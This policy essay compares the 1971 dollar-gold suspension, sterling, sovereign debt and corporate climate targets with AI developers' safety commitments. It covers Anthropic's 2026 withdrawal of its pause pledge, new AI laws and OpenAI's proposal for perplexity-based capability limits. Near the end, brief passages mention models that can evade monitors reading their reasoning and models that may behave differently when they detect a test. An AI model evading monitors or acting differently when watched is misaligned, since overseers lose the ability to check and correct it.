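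Central banks that trusted the promise and kept their dollars ended up with far less than if they had exchanged them for gold. A bank that held 35 million dollars in the summer of 1971, enough for a million ounces of gold, would have had about 54 million by the end of 1978 if it earned 6 percent interest. The gold would have been worth about 226 million at the London price. The United States gained from the same rise, since the 285 million ounces it kept were worth 10 billion dollars when Nixon spoke and would have been worth about 64 billion at the 1978 price. Not every central bank could have had the gold, and the suspension itself helped push the price up, but most of the loss still fell on the banks that had relied on the promise.

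### How much of the inflation to blame on the suspension

US consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent in 1970, about 3 percent in 1972, 11 percent in 1974 and 13.5 percent in 1980. Most of this inflation followed the end of the gold promise, but the suspension does not explain all of it. The dollar had already lost a quarter of its purchasing power between 1960 and 1971, according to ECAEF's *Reassessing the dollar’s global status*, a think-tank article. The 1972 figure was low partly because Nixon's wage and price controls delayed price increases.

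The suspension raised prices directly by making imports more expensive. The Smithsonian rates lowered the dollar by 12.5 percent against the currencies of America's main trading partners (Schenk 2021, *Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'*). At that rate, a German machine with an unchanged price in marks would cost an American buyer 14 percent more. Imports made up only about 5 percent of the economy, so even if sellers passed on the whole increase, the result would be a one-time rise of about 0.7 percent in the general price level.

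Oil prices did far more damage. Exporting countries nearly quadrupled them in the months around the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and raised them steeply again from 1979. The suspension contributed somewhat to higher oil prices, because oil is priced in dollars. In January 1972 the exporters won an 8.49 percent increase to make up for the dollar's devaluation, but that was tiny compared with the increase two years later.

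Monetary policy is harder to separate from the suspension, because the gold promise was supposed to restrain it. West Germany and Switzerland faced the same dollar price for oil and did not exchange their currencies for gold on demand, yet Chinn and Frankel note that both had a better record on inflation than the United States in the 1970s. Their rising currencies made oil cheaper for them, but those currencies rose partly because their central banks were stricter. A country could therefore keep inflation fairly low without a gold promise. Ending the promise gave the Federal Reserve more room to inflate, but the Fed had already been using the room it had before August 1971. The suspension probably deserves a modest share of the blame for the inflation, though nobody can say exactly how much.

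### Resentment and marks

Connally told the other leading finance ministers that the dollar "is our currency, but it's your problem". Schenk attributes the suspension to frustration with close allies, and it frustrated them in turn. Burns had feared a trade war, but the allies did not start one. European governments instead planned a regional system of fixed exchange rates and in 1979 launched the European Monetary System, which limited most movements between members' currencies to 2.25 percent either side of an agreed rate.

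Chinn and Frankel write that complaints about American neglect of the dollar provided part of the rationale for the European Currency Unit, which became the euro in 1999. By 2003 the euro made up 19.7 percent of the world's currency reserves. Some of this would have happened anyway, since European governments already had a plan for monetary union in 1970, before Nixon's speech. Even if we count the euro as a penalty for 1971, it arrived 28 years later, long after the November 1972 election that Nixon had been worrying about, in which he won 49 of the 50 states.

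In 1978, the United States came closest to suffering visibly for breaking its promise. The dollar was falling quickly, and on 1 November President Carter announced measures to support it. The New York stock market immediately had its biggest one-day rise up to then, and gold in London fell by more than 17 dollars an ounce, according to Past Daily (2017), an archive of old news broadcasts. The measures included borrowing foreign currencies to buy dollars. The United States raised 1.6 billion dollars' worth of German marks by selling bonds, according to BusinessWeek's *A corporate version of 'Carter bonds'?* (1978).

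Like the Roosa bonds of the 1960s, these bonds left the risk of a weaker dollar with American taxpayers. The United States normally borrowed in dollars, so having to borrow in another currency to get the marks it needed was embarrassing, but it was not very expensive. Foreign official claims on the United States grew by roughly 30 billion dollars in the same year, about twenty times the value of the mark bonds, so governments that supposedly distrusted the dollar were still accumulating it. The borrowing also had more recent causes than the suspension, including American inflation and a large trade deficit.

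### Why holders stayed

Central banks stayed with the dollar largely because they had no good substitute. *Stability or Upheaval?* (Eichengreen, Chiţu and Mehl, 2015) notes that West Germany and Japan, whose currencies were the obvious candidates, discouraged foreigners from using them as reserves. Both governments feared that an inflow of foreign money would push up their currencies and make their exports less competitive. Central banks could not switch to gold either, because until 1978 the IMF's rules barred members from paying more than the official price, and nobody would sell at that price.

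Habit also helped the dollar, because each central bank prefers the currency that others already use, which is the easiest to trade and borrow in. Chinn and Frankel studied reserves from 1973 to 1998 and estimated that only about 12 percent of any adjustment happens in a year. On one set of their estimates, if American inflation stayed 3 points above the average for industrial countries, a dollar share of 80 percent would eventually fall to about 73 percent, and half of that fall would take more than five years. So a real loss of confidence could have been under way in the mid-1970s without showing much in the figures, though the same estimates suggest that it would have been limited.

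Many of the largest holders of dollars were American allies. *Mars or Mercury?* (Eichengreen, Mehl and Chitu, 2017) estimates that a military alliance raises a currency's share of the partner's reserves by about 30 percentage points. The estimate is based on 19 countries before the First World War, so it is weak evidence about the 1970s, but it is consistent with Blessing's fear that converting Germany's dollars would lead the United States to withdraw troops from the country.

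When Britain devalued the pound by 14.3 percent in November 1967, its creditors did have an alternative. Overseas governments that kept their reserves in London could move into dollars, and in 1968 Britain had to guarantee the dollar value of most of their sterling to persuade them to stay. Sterling's share of world reserves still fell from 20 percent in 1965 to 4.2 percent in 1973 and 1.6 percent in 1977. The devaluation alone would have reduced it only to about 17.6 percent. Britain's economic decline would have eroded sterling's position anyway, but not necessarily so fast.

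The dollar fared worse after the United States broke its gold promise in 1933 than after it did so again in 1971. In the 1920s and early 1930s, sterling and the dollar each made up about 40 percent of the world's currency reserves. Foreign central banks sold much of both after Britain left gold in 1931 and the United States followed in 1933. They could still get gold from countries that had not yet suspended convertibility. In 1971 they had no such alternative, so they kept their dollars, even though the United States had behaved no better.

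On Farhi and Maggiori's account, the United States stood to lose a great deal in 1971. But it kept most of its privilege as an issuer. More than thirty years later, Chinn and Frankel reported that it still earned about 1.2 percentage points a year more on its investments abroad than it paid on its debts. The lack of rival issuers made the privilege both valuable and hard to take away.

### Anthropic after February 2026

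After Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dialled back its safety commitments. Mowshowitz found that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or retreating from its core safety promises.

The most committed critics objected to different things. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought a company that breaks a promise should answer for it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice, but concluded that the company now offered only statements of intent and that readers would have to decide how much to trust its leaders. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 Anthropic employees had told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI. After that assurance lapsed, the scaling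 policy became the reason to trust Anthropic, and now that reason was gone too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Others defended the change, including Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. He replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, but that the new commitments still had "some heft" because they let outsiders verify more.

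These critics mainly threatened to stop believing Anthropic. That does the company no immediate harm, but it may hurt when Anthropic next asks a rival or a government to rely on its word. Two of its remaining commitments apply only in relation to what competitors do, and they can influence those competitors only if the competitors believe them. Mowshowitz also thought the change would make other developers less willing to accept losses for safety, which would harm everyone. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real expense to itself. The short, six-week delay announced in November is the closest thing to such a pause so far.

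No employee is publicly known to have resigned over the change, but this is weak evidence that none did, because staff who leave over a policy often don't give a reason. There were no visible departures comparable to those that put pressure on OpenAI in the summer.

Anthropic's accounts show no sign that customers left in significant numbers. Fortune reported in November, from the company's securities filing, that third-quarter revenue was 17 billion dollars, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue had grown about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, which was the first full quarter after the withdrawal. The company had also raised money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares.

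This growth doesn't show that breaking the pledge cost Anthropic nothing, because we can't observe what it would have earned if it had kept the pledge. Suppose the withdrawal drove away 3 percent of sales. Third-quarter revenue would have been about 17.5 billion dollars if Anthropic had kept the pledge, and the company would be losing half a billion dollars a quarter that no reader of its accounts could detect. Other events may have raised sales and hidden such a loss. Anthropic's models improved during the year, and around the time of the change it won credit, even from Mowshowitz, for standing by its principles in a dispute with the US Department of War. Because we can't compare these figures with what would have happened otherwise, the slowdown to 47 percent growth in the third quarter isn't evidence of a delayed reaction from customers either. The figures rule out a collapse in demand,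 but they show little else about the effect of the withdrawal.

### A thousand climate targets

One company and one currency are too small a sample. Corporate climate targets provide a larger one, since they are also voluntary promises to the public about a shared danger, and many have come due. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They counted a target as failed if the company's final report showed less than 100 percent progress, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before the target period ended without having met it.

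| Result | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair belongs to the last group. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

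Some companies dropped a target to adopt a tougher one, so a disappearance doesn't always conceal a failure. But judging by disclosed emissions, 63 percent of the companies that dropped a target for total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, would have missed it. If that rate held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 companies in the full sample, or 28 percent, missed their targets, and fewer than a third of those reported a failure. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

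Jiang and colleagues then checked share prices in the three days around the news, the tone of press coverage, environmental ratings and the number of shareholder proposals, and found no significant harm to companies that failed. Newspapers covered only 3 of the 88 failures. Yet making the promises had brought companies better press and higher environmental ratings, though not higher share prices.

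With only 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. The weak version of the claim also does not obviously predict that most companies would meet their targets when failing apparently carried little penalty. One explanation is that many of the targets were easy. Companies in health care and finance, which emit relatively little, were among the most likely to succeed, and those in energy and materials were the least likely, which fits the strong version fairly well.

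Kraft Heinz and FedEx were exceptions. Newspapers put their failures in headlines, and over the following ten trading days their shares did about 5.8 and 4.2 percent worse than expected, respectively. Both also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, and other news may have moved the shares. All three companies that the press covered had admitted the failure in their own reports, while only 26 of the 78 companies that broke their promises and whose reports the researchers could find had done so.

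If only companies that admit missing a target are punished, a company that expects to miss its target does better to drop it quietly. This may explain why more targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure (34 percent) than elsewhere (22 percent). The researchers suggest that firms under more scrutiny may suffer less from dropping a target than from missing it, although less reliable reporting in the other countries could also explain the gap.

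Anthropic behaved more like FedEx than like Finnair, because it announced the end of its best-known promise and accepted the press coverage that followed. Developers that changed their frameworks without saying so, as Zhu found many had, attracted far less criticism. Given that openness drew more criticism, the critics who thanked Anthropic for its honesty were responding sensibly, but their thanks could not make up for the bad press.

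### Where breakers do pay

Political scientists who study governments have found more respect for promises than the climate figures suggest. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), examined an optional IMF rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade. She argued that governments that accepted it largely kept to it out of concern for their reputation. The IMF did little to enforce the rule, so the pressure came mainly from markets, where a country that broke it could lose business to one that kept it. Governments were also more likely to comply when others in their region did.

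Jana von Stein objected in 2005 that countries that accept such a rule are often the ones that would have followed it anyway. After accounting for this, she found that the commitment itself had much less effect. Similarly, an AI developer that promises to be careful might have been careful anyway, in which case its conduct is weak evidence that the promise had an effect.

Simmons's regional finding is still useful even if her estimate was too high. Governments and companies lose more by breaking a promise when others like them are keeping theirs. Canada and Germany had already floated their currencies, which made the US decision in 1971 somewhat easier to defend. Anthropic withdrew its pledge after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made allowances in their own commitments for less careful rivals.

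The best evidence that breaking a promise hurts whoever breaks it comes from lending to governments. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz studied three centuries of this lending and found that investors charge unfamiliar borrowers more, lower the rate as they build a record of repayment, and raise it or refuse to lend after a default. He also found that a government that defaults in a severe slump, when investors expected no better, damages its reputation less than one that could have paid, while a government that pays when everyone expects it to default improves its reputation. Argentina kept servicing its foreign debt through the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted, and Tomz attributes this largely to its wish to be known as a reliable borrower.

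His account also helps explain why the reaction to the August 1971 suspension was so mild. Foreign officials had known for years that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold if they asked for too much, so they learned little from the suspension. For the same reason, Yudkowsky had no need to revise his view of Anthropic in February 2026, while the people who did change their minds had believed what the company said.

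Lenders can punish a broken promise in a way that most other people can't, because a government that has defaulted usually needs to borrow again, and they can demand a higher interest rate or lend to someone else. The cases differ mainly in whether the people who relied on the promise noticed that it had been broken, could leave, and had a better alternative.

| Broken or abandoned promise | Did they notice? | Could they leave? | Had they somewhere to go? | Harm to the promiser |
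|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling's value, 1967 | Yes | Yes, gradually | The dollar | Large |
| Dollars for gold, 1971 | Yes | Only by hurting their own exporters | Hardly | Small for years |
| Government debt | Yes | Yes, by refusing new loans | Other borrowers | Higher interest or no loans |
| Emissions targets, usually | No | Yes | Other companies | None detected |
| Emissions targets, in headlines | Yes | Yes | Other companies | Shares fell in two cases |
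| Anthropic's pause pledge | Many did | Staff and customers could | Few good choices | Some trust; money unknown |

All three conditions seem to be necessary. Central banks noticed what Nixon had done but had no alternative to the dollar. Investors could have sold their shares in companies that missed their climate targets, but they seldom heard about the misses. The table can't prove the rule, since it has only six cases and they also differ in other ways, but the rule predicts the damage better than the seriousness of the broken promise does.

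With AI, the public meets only the first condition, because nobody can escape the risk from a dangerous model by cancelling a subscription. Anthropic's employees and customers can leave, but in February 2026 they had few better alternatives. OpenAI's rule about halting development also had an escape clause. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic because it had dropped its pledge would have struggled to find another leading developer with a firmer one, much as a central banker in 1971 would have struggled to find a better currency than the dollar.

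## What could make a safety commitment hold

Reputation did little to protect the gold promise, because central banks had nowhere better to put their money, and it did not save the pause pledge either. Such a commitment may still last if someone finds another way to make it harder to break, or makes it easy enough to keep. Laws and outside inspection mostly make breaking it harder, while promises that depend on what rivals do and limits shared by all developers mostly make keeping it easier.

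### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If it fails to follow the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The act also bars materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

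New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, takes effect at the same time, and requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could matter more than the fines, because an attorney general cannot sue over a violation that nobody outside the company knows about.

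The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the most serious risks. A developer can show that it does so by signing and following a Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework, check at least once a year whether they have followed it, and explain what changed and why in each new version. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under their framework's criteria. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

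These penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in the amount of California's maximum fine in about eight minutes. Larkfield, the invented developer, would lose 400 million dollars by waiting for its filters and, in one version of the example, only 100 million by breaking its promise. First fines in California and New York would raise the loss from breaking the promise to 102 million at most, still far less than the loss from waiting. If Larkfield had a turnover of 12 billion dollars, the largest European fine would add 360 million, for a total of 462 million, and waiting would be cheaper. But Larkfield might escape the fine, so it would have to think the full amount about 83 percent likely before waiting became the better choice.

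### The text that the law enforces

A developer can keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European law, but its rule about halting development of "Critical" models is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. It uses that document partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

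In the legal document, OpenAI still commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself, based on "the totality of available evidence". It describes its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

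Anthropic writes in version 3.0 of its policy that it handles laws such as California's SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew the pause pledge, but the pledge seems not to have been part of the text that the state could enforce.

A law of this kind therefore raises the penalty for breaking commitments in the legal text, but it also gives developers a reason to put fewer commitments there. The ban on misleading statements limits that incentive because it covers a developer's public statements about managing catastrophic risk in general. A company that broke a voluntary promise while claiming to keep it could still face a lawsuit.

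### Rewriting instead of breaking

The larger gap is that these laws hold a developer to its current safety framework but let it amend that framework. When the hired attackers get around Larkfield's filters on the fourth day, the company could release the model anyway and risk a fine, or it could first amend its framework so that filters need to withstand only three days of attack. After an amendment, California requires the new text and a justification within 30 days, by which time the model might have been on sale for weeks. The act sets no standard for the justification, so Larkfield could cite its rival's release.

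Nixon would have needed a vote in Congress to raise the gold price but not to suspend gold sales, and he chose to suspend them. He had other reasons to dislike devaluation, but the legal requirement affected how the United States got out of its promise more than whether it did. A law that restricted the Treasury more directly reserved part of the gold stock to back banknotes, but Congress repealed it in March 1968 after it became inconvenient. The repeal still required a bill and a public debate, whereas a developer can rewrite its safety framework without either.

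A notice period would narrow the gap. A law could let developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but make them wait six months before any weaker version took effect. Larkfield would then gain nothing by rewriting the rule, because it could finish its filters in four months. Nixon could not have given such notice without starting a run on US gold, but a developer could give it without that risk. However, a developer would have to keep a mistaken rule for six months, and might write vaguer rules to protect itself. California's act instead lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it.

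A state can probably bind a company to a safety commitment better than the IMF could bind a state, as long as it wants to and finds out about a breach in time. In 1971 the United States let the dollar float, contrary to the IMF's Articles, and the Fund imposed no penalty. The Fund was in a weak position because the United States was its largest member, with the most votes, and the other members held their reserves largely in dollars. California and the European Commission have courts to enforce their rules, and a developer has no vote on whether they act. Giving up either market would also hurt a developer far more than a fine.

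### Promises tied to rivals

A competitor-contingent commitment applies only if rivals are behind or meet a comparable standard. It is easier to keep than an unconditional promise because it lapses when keeping it would be hardest. Anthropic made three such commitments when it dropped the pause pledge.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
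| Competitors are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic judges whether each scenario has arisen and whether its own model counts as highly capable. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. Much of that information concerns rivals' unreleased models, which rivals have strong reasons to hide. In the first scenario, a company can carry on if it concludes that a competitor is close behind, so it has the same incentive to misjudge its rivals that it once had to misjudge its own models.

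The obvious objection is that these promises may never take effect. American developers are usually only months apart, so a clear lead is rare, and one careless competitor is enough to release a developer from the second promise. If every developer adopted only the second promise, they could all continue indefinitely, each truthfully reporting that the others had not yet met the standard. The third promise is the most likely to apply, because it needs only one careful competitor and an affordable safeguard, but it also requires the least of developers.

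The reply is that such promises reduce the loss from going first. If Larkfield waits while its rival sells an equally capable model, it loses 400 million dollars, mostly because customers switch. If the rival has promised to hold its model back until its safeguards match Larkfield's, those customers have no equally capable model to switch to, and Larkfield might lose only 100 million dollars in postponed sales. Even a developer under no obligation might then find caution worthwhile, provided it believed the rival's promise. Anthropic hopes for something like this, writing that the commitments may help to avoid an accidental race to the bottom if others invest in showing how safe their systems are.

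The arrangement between Washington and Bonn in the 1960s suggests when a conditional promise can work. The Bundesbank kept its dollars instead of exchanging them for gold, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise withdraw the troops protecting West Germany. Both governments could count the troops and the dollars, so each could check what the other was doing. AI developers cannot observe each other's safeguards nearly as well, and their conditional promises will stay weak until they can.

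### Letting outsiders in

The simplest outside check is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion when a framework changes. Producing one takes a developer almost no effort, and redlines would have revealed many of the changes that Zhu could not find in developers' own accounts. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and to log the differences, but a log written by the company can leave changes out. Redlines may also be needed because more climate targets disappeared in countries with compulsory disclosure, which suggests that a rule that exposes broken promises but not rewritten ones might encourage developers to rewrite theirs.

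Outside reviewers can also assess whether the company's reasoning is sound. When Anthropic's policy requires a review, the reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and those doing the work cannot be related to its staff or live with them. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

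Reviewers chosen by the company they review have a reason to be lenient if they hope to be invited back. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments by invited experts as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. Anthropic tries to deal with this conflict of interest by ruling out reviewers whose income depends entirely on companies like itself. Audits required by law, as in Illinois, would at least stop a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether.

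Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and see what is happening before it publishes anything. At Larkfield, one would have known on the fourth day that the attackers had got around the filters, and would have noticed if managers had then shortened the test. An outside reviewer might have read about it months later, in a report written by those managers. How well embedded evaluators deter developers depends largely on whether they can publish what they find or take it to a regulator. This access would also solve part of the problem with conditional promises, since evaluators at several companies could confirm that a rival's safeguards exist without revealing how they work.

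Internal governance is weaker because the people who review a change to a commitment belong to the organisation that wants the change. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, and it approved ending the pause pledge. Even Burns, who ran an independent central bank, publicly supported the decision he had opposed at Camp David. A board can slow a decision and make its members accountable for it, but they face the same pressure from lost revenue as the chief executive.

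Employees may be more useful, because they are among the few people who can hurt a developer by leaving. Anthropic's rules help them learn when they have reason to leave. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the company shares unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff and allows anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy. Staff must be able to send these complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

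In September 2026 the federal government encouraged several of these checks without requiring them. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits are to be internal and external, and that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

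The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms less favorably, as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external audits would still improve on the 2023 White House commitments, which gave outsiders no way to check whether companies were protecting their model weights. But the improvement will be small if the companies choose the auditors and nobody publishes the results.

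### A limit measured in perplexity

Near the end of 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how capable their models may become before safeguards catch up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal scores on a measure called perplexity and argued that all developers should use it. He acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

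Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next were given probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the model's loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

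OpenAI's test text is internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The table's last two columns convert the published losses, assuming they are natural logarithms. The final column is the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
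|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki proposed a first "common limit", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects the monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable, and gave a successor to them as an example of a sufficient advance. This limit would have an exit condition, which Nixon's "temporary" suspension lacked. But Pachocki did not specify the first limit or the exact milestone for lifting it.

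In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea and set out two principles. The first was that limits on AI's capability relative to people could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second was that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" but, as Constantin notes, did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit.

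### Scores that do not match

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that each company measures its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable.

The way companies divide text into tokens adds to the difficulty. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, a company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that divides it into 125 reports 0.64. If companies had to stop training once loss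 per token fell to 0.70, the second would have to stop and the first could continue.

Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that distortion, since both models would score 0.2 on a passage of 400 characters. Scores would still depend on which company's code was used, because repetitive code is easier to predict. To fix that, developers would need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and someone other than the developers would have to keep it secret and run the test. Resolving this technical objection therefore depends largely on whom the companies would trust with access to their models.

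Developers could each set a limit on their own scale, as Kaplan understands Pachocki to have suggested. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a post by Mowshowitz, accepts that scores need not be comparable at first, because the trend within one company's models is informative. That trend is enough for tracking progress but not for a shared promise. If each developer chose both the test and the limit, outsiders could not compare their restraint, just as they could not have compared gold promises if each country had defined its own ounce. The lack of a common scale also makes it harder to establish whether Anthropic has a clear lead, which weakens its promise to delay when it has one.

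Kaplan's other objection would remain even with a common test. Perplexity does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan warned that if developers limited only pretraining, they would turn to more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have restrained very little of that progress.

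Pachocki allowed for other measurements, and a limit could be based more directly on monitoring. OpenAI's legal framework already describes a tier for models that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read their reasoning. A limit set at that tier would address the danger itself, for which perplexity is only a proxy. But a developer can calculate perplexity the same way every time, while testing a model's ability to evade monitors is difficult, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

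In this exchange, one competitor did follow the other. OpenAI disclosed commercially useful information on 22 November. Don't Worry About the Vase then urged Anthropic to respond in kind, and Anthropic did so twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Publishing a curve is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this is little evidence of whether a competitor would also follow a pause. But conditional promises depend on this sort of exchange, because it gives each company some of the evidence it lacks about the other.

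### Who checks and who enforces

Amodei's proposal emphasizes enforcement more. The legislation he outlined in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Proposal | What would trigger restraint | Who would verify | Who would enforce |
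|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Risk assessments and tests; a much stronger model | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers, each scoring itself | Nobody named |
| Altman and Brockman | Capability thresholds, with perplexity as a shared measure | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Kaplan also raises the idea of embedded evaluators in the post, according to The Rupture Brief, so the two companies differ more over verification than over whether limits are desirable. Pachocki later told *MIT Technology Review* that "we must establish a stopping point". OpenAI's proposals are early and could still gain a verifier and an enforcer. Altman has presented them as a contribution to the standards companies agreed to develop under the White House Accord.

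The history of the dollar suggests that a safety commitment needs a means of enforcement as well as a clear measure. Under the Bretton Woods system, governments had better measures than any AI developer has proposed. Everyone knew what an ounce of gold was, and anyone could see whether an exchange rate had moved by more than 1 percent. When the United States let the dollar float, its partners knew without an investigation, but any means they had of stopping it would have hurt them too.

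A shared limit makes restraint easier only while nearly everyone keeps to it. When France left the London Gold Pool, the other members had to sell more gold to hold the same price, and within a year they gave up. Similarly, if one of five developers ignored a shared limit, it would take customers from the other four, and each of them would find the limit harder to keep. A government that could block the fifth developer's training would prevent this at home, but it would need an agreement between states to do so abroad. Enforcing that agreement would raise the same difficulty that the IMF faced.

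A government that feared falling behind another country might also relax a legal limit, for much the same reason that developers loosened their frameworks. OpenAI, while arguing for limits, wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, partly for their security. American creditors had a similar problem in 1933, when Congress cancelled the gold clauses they relied on.
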